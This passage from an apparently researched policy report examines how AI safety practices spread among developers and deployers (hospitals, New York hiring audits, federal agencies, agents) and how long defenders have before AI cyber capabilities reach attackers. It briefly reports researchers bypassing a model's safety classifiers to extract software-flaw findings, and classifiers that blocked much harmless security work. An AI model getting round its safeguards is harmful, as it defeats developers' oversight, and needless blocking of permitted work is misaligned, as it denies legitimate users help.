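| Monitoring, classifiers and bans that the developer enforces on downloaded copies | – | Cannot spread | No end |

These rows have no defensible average. Some of the lags have no end, so a mean would be infinite, and leaving those out would make safeguards seem to spread quickly by counting only the ones that were adopted. A median works for one practice in one stated group if more than half of the group has adopted it. Even then, it can go out of date in either direction. For example, a company that copied the leaders' 2024 promises to pause would now be stricter than the leaders.

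Evaluators could in principle measure the lag in months for any behaviour they can test. Gray Swan could run its cheating scenarios on the leading models of the past two years, find the first one that cheated as rarely as Gemini 4 Neon, and count the months between the two models' releases. Epoch AI uses the same method for abilities. It would also work for refusals and resistance to hijacking, as long as evaluators kept the test fixed and stated whether they were testing the weights alone or the whole service.

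## How safety practices spread among organisations that deploy AI

An organisation can deploy a well-tested model badly. It may use the model on people who differ from those in the developer's tests, act on its answers without checking them, or never find out how often it is wrong. Precautions such as testing on local data, bias audits, human review and monitoring have taken years to spread, even where a rule requires them. Most US hospitals with predictive AI now test most of it, but independent hospitals have made almost no progress. US federal agencies have had rules for their riskiest AI since March 2024, yet over 85% of the high-impact uses they had deployed by the 2025 inventory lacked some required safety information. Few New York employers publish the bias audits that a city law requires for hiring algorithms, although nobody knows how many of them have to.

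### A sepsis alarm that hospitals installed before outsiders tested it

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of it. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before one of the first large independent tests of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021), was published.

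Wong and colleagues checked the scores from Epic's sepsis model for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model gave the sepsis stay the higher score 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would achieve 50%. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

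The hospitals could install the model with little effort because it came with software they already used. Testing it took a research team and months of patient records, and the results appeared two and a half years after the first scores in the study. Epic released a reworked version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Neither Epic's figures nor Michigan's show how well the model works at another hospital, which is the argument for local testing.

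### Most hospitals test, but the independent ones have stalled

The best data on local testing come from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed the answers of 2,425 hospitals in 2023. About 65% used predictive models, according to a summary by the University of Minnesota. Of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, for example by comparing false alarms across racial groups.

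Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, added the next round of the survey. By their count, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI tested it for accuracy in 2024, 74% for bias, and 79% monitored it after installation. This looks like a big improvement on Nong and colleagues' figures, but most of the difference comes from counting hospitals that test only some or a few of their models. Counted that way, the 2023 figures were already 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias. The real change was in thoroughness, as more hospitals tested all or most of their models:

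| Hospitals testing all or most of their predictive models | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals with predictive AI | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Part of a multi-hospital group | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Epic customers | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Customers of other record suppliers | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |
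| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% |

Nearly all the progress was at hospitals that belong to a group or use Epic. The gap in accuracy testing between hospitals in a group and independent hospitals grew from 22 to 35 percentage points in one year. An average over all hospitals therefore gives a misleading impression of steady diffusion.

Even so, independent hospitals are not clearly the larger source of risk, because only 37% of them use predictive AI, compared with 86% of grouped hospitals. Multiplying these rates by the share of users that do not test most of their models for accuracy gives about 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all grouped ones. For bias, the figures are 26% and 33%. Slow adoption has so far partly protected patients at the hospitals that are slowest to test AI. If those hospitals caught up in using AI before they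 caught up in testing it, they would become the larger source of risk.

The share of all hospitals that used predictive AI without testing most of it for bias fell from about 37% in 2023 to 31% in 2024.

These are self-reports, and about half of the hospitals did not respond, though Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for that. The survey also didn't cover how good the tests were or whether a bad result led a hospital to switch a model off. The person answering, usually the chief information officer, often didn't know whether anyone had tested the models. In 2024, 15% of hospitals gave this answer about accuracy, 21% about bias and 18% about monitoring. That seems to leave only 3 to 5% that definitely tested nothing. Executives not knowing whether models were tested may be a more common problem than hospitals deciding not to test, and a hospital whose executives don't know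 is unlikely to react quickly when a model starts to fail.

In the newest round of the survey, which covers 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, mostly to write notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The share with generative AI built into their health records rose from 32% to 61% in a year. The study has no figures on testing. The testing questions in the 2024 survey covered only predictive models, whose scores a hospital can compare with what happened to each patient. Generated notes are harder to check because someone has to read each one against the recording. Nobody has published national figures on how many hospitals do that, so there is least evidence about safeguards for the kind of hospital AI that is growing fastest.

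### New York's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers may use an automated tool to help choose staff only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The audit must be independent, and its main result is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women to the next round, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The city's rules leave much of the rest to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

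In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the required documents as a job applicant would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. A separate search found only 19 published audits from the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

The 95% of employers with no published audit did not necessarily break the law, because some may have had no duty to publish one. Some employers don't use algorithms to screen candidates. Others use one but have decided that it falls outside the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers make that decision themselves and don't have to tell anyone. Some will have broken the law, but outsiders can't distinguish them from employers that had no duty to publish.

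Wright and colleagues found published audits for 4.6% of the employers they checked. That figure is the share of employers the law covers multiplied by the share of covered employers that comply. If the law covered a tenth of the employers, nearly half of those complied, whereas if it covered half, about 9% did. Even a more thorough search for audits could not separate coverage from compliance without a record of which employers use which tools.

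The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has had the same trouble. It checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These are potential breaches in a small sample, so they don't give a citywide rate, but they suggest that the department's count was far too low.

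DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing this law, because applicants rejected by an algorithm do not know to complain if the employer illegally fails to disclose it. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled most when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has since promised to adopt most of the recommendations. If it does, effective enforcement will have begun at least two and a half years after the law took effect.

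### Federal agencies and the April 2026 deadline

US federal agencies offer better evidence than employers because they have to list their uses of AI. The safety rules for those uses are in a memorandum known as M-25-21, Vought (2025), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). A use of AI is *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For each such use, an agency must:

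- test it before deployment
- complete an impact assessment, including a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it
- monitor it for harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- let affected people appeal to a human, when appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and had to stop any high-impact use that fell short. A Biden-era memorandum of March 2024 had already set much the same requirements. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* reports that OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses under those earlier rules. The 2024 inventory listed 351 uses as affecting rights or safety, so extensions were common. The new memorandum then gave every agency another year.

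The deadline changed what some agencies did. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on enquiries to 28 agencies. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the standards. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safety information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to development or retired them. But NASA was still working on monitoring for its one high-impact use and had not completed an independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updated inventories and did not reply. Homeland Security's tools include an app that identifies people from photographs taken during law enforcement operations.

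The government-wide inventory shows how incomplete the records are. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in active deployment lacked at least some of the required information. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* breaks the answers down by safeguard for all 445:

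| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Human fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

A blank answer does not mean that the safeguard is missing. Many of the 445 uses are still in development, where testing may not be due yet, and the file may lack some answers that agencies added around the deadline. Even among the roughly 127 uses with answers, which are more informative, only about a third had testing in place and one in eight had an appeal process.

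### Waivers and relabelling

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Agencies have hardly used this option. FedScoop found one active waiver, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document search tool that was not high-impact.

An agency can exempt a use from all seven practices by deciding that it is not high-impact. This is easier than using a waiver, which applies only to the practices it names and which the agency has to certify again each year and report to OMB within 30 days. Brookings was able to trace 207 uses that counted as affecting rights or safety in the 2024 inventory, and 32 of them had lost the high-risk label by 2025, including nine law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. In another 110 cases, agencies decided that a use was not high-impact even though it belonged to a category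 that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

Some of these decisions look reasonable. For example, the Department of Energy removed the label from two general office assistants, which are unlikely to be the principal basis for decisions affecting anyone's rights. But agencies most often argue that the AI merely informs a human decision, which is true of almost any tool when a person makes the final decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to establish whether AI was part of a decision at all. Under the existing test, a nominal human check can help an agency argue that the AI is not the principal basis, which would free the agency from having to show that the check works.

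The Small Business Administration (SBA) had listed no high-impact uses of AI, but its inspector general found a pilot, missing from the inventory, that looked for fraud in pandemic loans. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reports that managers did not consider the pilot high-impact even though it could flag a loan as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and M-25-21 lists fraud detection in government services among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. Small pilots can be exempt from the safeguards only if an agency's chief AI officer certifies them and the agency keeps a central record. The SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not yet convened its AI governance board. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

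The IRS, the US tax agency, seems to have done some checks without documenting them. Inspectors examined five of its AI uses. Staff said they had checked the quality of the data for them, but four of the five had no testing documents (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). Undocumented tests are better than none, but nobody can repeat them after the tool changes or the staff leave. The IRS said it would finish the impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline and 32 months after the first version of the rules.

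None of the seven practices requires agencies to report individual failures to an outside body. The hospital survey doesn't cover incident reports, and New York's hiring law doesn't require them. There isn't even a rough estimate of how many deployers report failures this way.

### AI agents

Agents can send emails or change files as well as answer questions, so a careless deployment can do more damage. Many companies build agents on another developer's model, so they both deploy that model and supply their own customers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information about 30 prominent agents. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had their own safety document.

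As with the New York audits, a missing document doesn't prove that nobody ran the tests. But every product in the index is an AI agent, so doubts about who is covered can't explain the gaps the way they might in New York. Most of the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish extensive tests. The safety reports for those models aren't an adequate substitute, because the tests can't cover every combination of tools and permissions that another company adds. For example, the damage from a hijacked agent depends on which files and accounts that company lets it reach.

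Careful deployment is expensive for a company that wants to buy an agent. The company can either test the product itself, which takes skills most companies lack, or trust the supplier.

### How long a safety feature takes to reach most cars

A safeguard can take a long time to spread even when it works and every manufacturer has adopted it, as automatic emergency braking in cars shows. The system, which stops a car when the driver fails to react, first appeared on a few luxury models. Twenty carmakers later pledged to fit it to nearly all their light vehicles for the US market, and all of them have done so, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Vehicle Manufacturers Fulfilled Autonomous Braking Pledge* (2024). The last five fitted it to more than 95% of the vehicles they produced in the year to August 2023.

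The cars on the road are far behind. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an insurer-funded research body, estimates how many registered vehicles have each feature. The 2023 edition of these estimates, on the website of its sister organisation IIHS, put automatic braking at 23% of registered vehicles in 2022 and predicted 47% for 2027, a gain of just under five percentage points a year. Owners rarely add the system to an old car, so it spreads only as fast as new cars replace old ones. HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) concludes that a new feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles on the road.

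At the predicted pace, more than half of all vehicles will have automatic braking in 2028. The rest will take much longer because some people drive very old cars. An earlier HLDI forecast, reported by Automotive Fleet, predicted that 95% of vehicles would have it by 2045, more than twenty years after nearly every new car did.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards that come with a new AI version. If every new version included a safeguard, nearly all use on the OpenRouter marketplace would have it within about a year. Self-hosted models would take three to five years, if organisations replace them as slowly as ordinary software. Even that is much faster than for cars, but both estimates hold only if every developer includes the safeguard, and many do not.

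Safety measures can spread faster through hosted AI than through cars. A developer that adds a filter for harmful requests to its service can protect every customer the same day, including those on old versions. A carmaker could do something similar only with a software update, and only for cars that already have the right sensors and brakes.

The comparison with cars is too optimistic for practices that deployers must carry out themselves. A car buyer gets the brakes without doing anything, and they keep working. Local testing describes only the version tested, so each replacement makes the old results less reliable. A hospital whose supplier changes the model every three months would need to test four times a year to keep its results current. New York's annual audit can be out of date for the same reason if the supplier updates the tool soon afterwards. Rapid replacement, which spreads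 built-in safeguards quickly, therefore makes local testing harder to keep up. Human review doesn't expire in this way, but it takes staff time for every decision, and a busy office can let it lapse without anyone outside noticing.

### What speeds adoption

Mandates have worked best where outsiders could tell who had to comply. The federal deadline led agencies to fill in records, pause tools and withdraw a few, while New York's law produced only a handful of audits. Both let deployers judge whether the rule applied to them, but agencies had to publish a list of their AI uses, so journalists and inspectors general could challenge omissions. The carmakers' pledge succeeded without legal force, probably because it set a percentage of production and a date, which let anyone check whether they had met it. The AI companies that promised safety frameworks at Seoul had no comparable measure of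 what qualified as a framework.

A mandate that covers only new products does little to change those already in use. US law has required rear cameras in new cars since 2018, but not rear parking sensors. HLDI expected 73% of registered vehicles to have cameras by 2027 and 63% to have the sensors, a difference of about two years at the usual pace of replacement. This is only a rough guide, because the two features were not equally common to begin with. A rule that applied only to new purchases would probably be similarly slow to affect AI that organisations host themselves. M-25-21 avoids this problem by covering existing uses as well.

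Suppliers' defaults strongly influence which AI models hospitals use, because most hospitals take what their record system offers. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their records supplier. The sepsis model spread this way before anyone had tested it widely, but suppliers can distribute testing tools the same way. Among Epic customers, 80% tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other hospitals. The Epic customers' rate had risen by 11 points in a year, while the others' stayed flat. Epic began to offer free validation software in 2024, probably too late to explain much of that rise, as the survey closed in September. Epic's customers also tend to be larger hospitals that belong to groups, and the published testing rates aren't adjusted for that.

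Relying on a convenient supplier can also slow the spread of safety practices. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* notes that, in Nong and colleagues' data, hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that used their supplier's. This partly reflects expertise, since a hospital with the staff to build a model can also test one. But buyers of a ready-made tool may also assume that someone else has already checked it.

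Large hospital groups can spend less per hospital on testing because much of the cost is fixed. If a proper validation costs $50,000 (an invented figure), twenty hospitals that share the model and the results pay $2,500 each, while an independent hospital pays the full amount. This could explain why for-profit hospitals, many of which belong to large chains, report the most testing. The saving is smaller if patients differ between the hospitals, because an average over all twenty can hide a model's failure at one of them, so some may need separate tests.

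Money and staff matter even when organisations must comply. In Nong and colleagues' data, hospitals with higher profit margins tested more. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, found that staff cuts had left the IRS with too few skilled people to support or develop AI tools. The agency also had no workforce plan to identify the skills it lacked. If the people who would have validated a tool have left, the agency's realistic options are to switch it off, miss the compliance deadline or decide that the tool isn't high-impact.

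## How much time defenders get and how they use it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit software flaws with almost no human help. Downloadable models could find flaws as well as a model of that class about four and a half months later, and could carry out attacks about as well after roughly seven. This gave defenders time to repair some software, but not all of it, before most attackers had a comparable tool. Even if every fix had been ready on the first day, about a sixth of vulnerable installations would still have been unpatched after four and a half months, given how quickly organisations install urgent fixes. Cryptography takes years to replace, so a head start of a few months covers much less of that work.

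### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the head start defenders get an *adaptation buffer*. This is the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, but most attackers cannot do it yet.

Toner argues that any given AI ability becomes harder to restrict as it gets cheaper to reproduce. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few enormous computing clusters. But to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of everyone's hands, it has to watch more people every year, and eventually anyone with a good gaming computer. Toner concludes that trying to deny access forever would be invasive and would fail, but that delaying access is valuable if defenders use the time.

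Developers can lengthen a buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which postpones its end. Forecasters can start the buffer sooner by predicting an ability earlier, because Toner counts from the first clear forecast, which may come before any model has the ability. She thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI described its models as close to being able to do this.

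Toner doubts that this will be enough if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive within a few years. A new technique could also suddenly end a buffer by making models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She limits the argument to misuse by people, because society has little experience of adapting to machines that act against their developers.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give a framework for deciding how to use this time. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI ability while taking its spread as given. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile, *defence* prevents the initial harm from that use, and *remedy* limits the damage afterwards. If the threat is ransomware in hospitals, prosecuting the gangs is avoidance, installing a software fix is defence, and keeping paper procedures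 so that wards can work without computers is remedy. Society has to repeatedly assess the risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing frontier models in stages, and letting defenders use them while widely available models are still behind.

Defence has the strictest deadline, because it has to reach vulnerable systems before the ability reaches attackers. Suppose a warning comes *w* months before the first capable model, and copies without safeguards appear *L* months after it. Defenders need *r* months to recognise the problem, *f* months to produce a fix, and *i* months to install it. Since *i* differs from one system to the next, the outcome is a proportion:

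share still exposed = share of systems for which *i* > *w* + *L* − *r* − *f*

With no advance warning, a seven-month lag and three months spent on producing the fix, four months remain for installing it.

### From Mythos Preview to downloadable models

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, so it gave the model first to organisations that could repair widely used software.

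| Date in 2026 | Days since the announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview to large technology and finance companies and over 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and the same model with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a few trusted partners |
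| 12 June | 66 | A US export-control order leads Anthropic to suspend both |
| 1 July | 85 | Fable 5 returns |
| 14 August | 129 | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights |
| 25 August | 140 | Z.ai publishes the weights |
| November | 208 to 237 | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which does about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks |

Fable 5 may not have ended defenders' buffer, because its classifiers blocked most security work, including much that was harmless. The US government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the classifiers and made the model identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but it named the models,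 so others could check the claim.

The order also took a tool away from defenders, because partners lost access to Mythos 5. Some US organisations got it back only after the government approved this on 26 June. Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The buffer for finding flaws ended with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* summarises Z.ai's tests, in which the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where a model has to locate and confirm known flaws in source code, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was still well behind at building attacks, scoring 54% on ExploitBench compared with 78% for Mythos 5, and the buffer for that skill lasted until November.

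The Italian article *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* reports that Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, three days before the company's deadline. By 2 September the main model had about 94,000 downloads, and volunteers had already made compressed versions for smaller machines.

Two forecasts of the buffer's length were about right. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived slightly before that range began. A co-founder of Z.ai said in June that China would have one by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Forecasters were less sure how Beijing would handle such a model. In July, three of ChinaTalk's writers put the probability of a release with minimal government intervention, the outcome closest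 to what followed, at 20%, 35% and 45%. Two of them thought China was more likely to restrict the model to ministries and trusted companies first.

### How many systems would still be open

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of software flaws that attackers are already using. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, by Qualys, a company that sells scanning and patching tools, tracks how long the company's customers leave these flaws open. It counts each flaw on each machine separately, across more than 10,000 organisations. In 2025, 35.0% of these instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, 20.6% after 91 days, 13.4% after 182 days and 9.0% after 364 days.

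The next table interpolates between such points. The third column assumes the fix comes out 90 days into the buffer, because 90 days is the software industry's usual limit for keeping a newly found flaw secret.

| Length of buffer | Still open if the fix is ready on day one (2025) | Still open if the fix takes 90 days (2025) | Still open if the fix is ready on day one (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 18% | 34% | 12% |
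| 7 months | 12% | 18% | 8% |
| 12 months | 9% | 10% | 5% |

Extending the buffer has diminishing returns. If fixes are ready at once, going from four months to seven gets another 6% of installations fixed, and the next five months add only 3%. Producing the fix on the first day instead of the ninetieth helps much more when the buffer is short. With a four-month buffer, it raises the share of installations fixed by 16 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, Z.ai's eleven-day delay added about one point.

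Applying the 2025 curve to the actual dates gives 16% of installations still vulnerable when the GLM-5.3 weights came out, or 29% if the fix took 90 days. By November, the share is 11 to 12%, or 16 to 18% with the slower fix.

Any realistic buffer will hardly help the last tenth. In the final twelve weeks of the year Qualys tracked, the share still open fell by just 0.7 percentage points. Qualys blames unclear ownership, systems too old or too critical to interrupt, and a lack of automatic installation. Some products take much longer than average to fix. Organisations took an average of 263 days to fix one flaw in Cisco's network software and 459 days for one in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications. Such systems need protection that doesn't depend on a fix, such as isolation from the internet or a second login factor.

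The table is too optimistic for flaws that AI discovers. CISA's list covers flaws under active attack, which organisations have the strongest reason to fix. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2*, an older Cyentia study of all kinds of flaws at 12 firms, found a median time to fix of 90 days, with 18% still open after a year. Qualys' customers also pay to find their flaws, which many small organisations do not. However, Qualys reports a lower share still open among flaws it rates critical, at 12% after 90 days.

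The share of unpatched installations also understates the risk to an organisation, because an intruder may need only one of them. If a company has 20 affected machines and each has a 12% chance of still being unpatched, the chance that at least one is unpatched is 92%. The true figure is lower because unpatched machines cluster in neglected offices. Still, Verizon's annual study of breaches shows that incomplete repairs are common. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43. These data predate the models of 2026.

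### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Mythos Preview made software flaws much easier to find than to fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reports that the project's partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects had found another 6,202 that the model rated as serious. Human experts had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the projects, and they had fixed 75.

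Anthropic expected many more fixes as the usual 90 days ran out, so 14% is an early count, not a final success rate. But some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies found it easier to repair their own code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product fixed over 2,100 flaws using a model already on general sale.

Having more fixes to install can also slow installation. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of flaw instances in Qualys' data grew by 78%. The median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days for the instances that organisations fixed, but the share still open after four weeks rose from 27% to 35%. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, takes this as proof that only automated repair can keep up. Qualys sells automated repair, and nobody has tested its claim against alternatives such as larger security teams. Still, a backlog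 of fixes is a plausible explanation. CIS's *Security Stagflation* also describes backlogs that forced the programme for reporting flaws in cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, to close.

When the system for handling vulnerability reports is congested, reporting another minor flaw helps defenders little and may leave them worse off. It makes more sense to first fix the flaws that weaker models could exploit, because attackers will get those models next.

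Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, as in Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3. Attackers may therefore catch up on a given flaw soon after its fix comes out, even if models that can find such flaws unaided are months away.

Defenders also have to find the same flaws that attackers would. If they find a fraction *c* of those flaws and a fraction *s* of installations stays unrepaired, the exposed share is 1 − *c*(1 − *s*). With *s* at 12% and *c* assumed to be 80% for illustration, the exposed share is about 30%, and missed flaws account for about two-thirds of it. This is the best argument for giving defenders the strongest model early in cases where a weaker one would find many of the flaws but not all.

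Some attackers never needed to wait for AI. According to Google figures cited by Qualys, attackers in 2025 began using the average exploited flaw seven days before its fix came out. A buffer protects against people who become capable attackers only with AI's help, but does little against those who were already experts.

### Cryptography that takes years to replace

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They informed the US government first, and they are keeping the methods and the names of the algorithms secret. They see no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected, and both companies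 now plan to switch to them in the first half of 2027.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency had already urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). After a US briefing, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, but it too saw no immediate threat. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that much of online finance relies on.

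Here defenders have to protect old equipment, such as payment terminals, medical devices and industrial controllers that depend on cryptography their makers chose years ago. The danger doesn't come from the old AI models that people still use.

If the average lag of about seven months applied, downloadable models could make the same discoveries around the start of July 2027. The two companies, which had the earliest warning, expect to finish their own switch at almost exactly that time. Defenders could have longer, because the lag is measured from a model's release and these models are unreleased. They could also have far less time, because a mathematical method fits in a short document, and if one leaked, an attacker would no longer need a model that could discover it. Other researchers could also find the method sooner because they know from the announcement that it exists.

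Everyone else will need much longer. In March 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre set out a timetable for British organisations to replace cryptography that quantum computers could break. They have until 2028 to find it and plan its replacement, until 2031 to replace the most important parts, and until 2035 to finish. On that schedule, the most important systems would stay exposed for up to four years after July 2027, and the rest for up to eight.

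Replacing a cryptographic method is slow because both ends of a connection have to support the new one. A bank can add the new method to its servers quickly, but it has to keep accepting the old one until every shop terminal has changed. Attackers may be able to target the old method until then. Some devices have their cryptography fixed in hardware. Software that updates itself switches much faster, and Google's Chrome browser has used a quantum-resistant method alongside an older one by default since 2024.

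SHA-1, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a file, shows how long some systems can take to replace flawed technology. Researchers announced a serious mathematical weakness in it in 2005, and others produced the first practical forgery in 2017. In 2022 the US standards agency NIST gave organisations until the end of 2030 to stop using it. Defenders had twelve years' warning before the first forgery, but some systems could still be using SHA-1 more than a decade after it.

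For secret data, even a completed switch may come too late. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule compares three periods: how long the data must stay secret (*x*), how long it takes to replace the cryptography (*y*) and how long until someone can break it (*z*). If *x* + *y* > *z*, some secrets will come out too early, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and read it later. Suppose medical records must stay private for 20 years and a hospital needs 5 years to switch. It is already too late to protect all the records unless the break is at least 25 years away. A forged signature, by contrast, is useful only while some system still accepts the old method.

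Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which of these problems their discoveries create. An organisation can still begin now, because the replacement is the same whichever algorithm turns out to be weak. But without knowing which algorithm that is, it can't tell which of its thousands of systems to do first.

The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause might delay the next discovery, but it would not protect devices that are vulnerable to the present one, and defenders could lose their warning if someone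 else made the next discovery first.

### Most defenders are outside the programme

Restricted release leaves out nearly all defenders. By June, Anthropic's programme had about 200 organisations, at most 0.1% of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that the company thought would probably need the most advanced tools.

The 200 organizations were not a random sample, however. They maintain software that others depend on, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. One repair at Microsoft or Apple protects customers who have never heard of Mythos Preview. This works well for flaws in products that update automatically, but it doesn't help with a hospital's custom software or a badly configured network, where defenders have to find the problems themselves.

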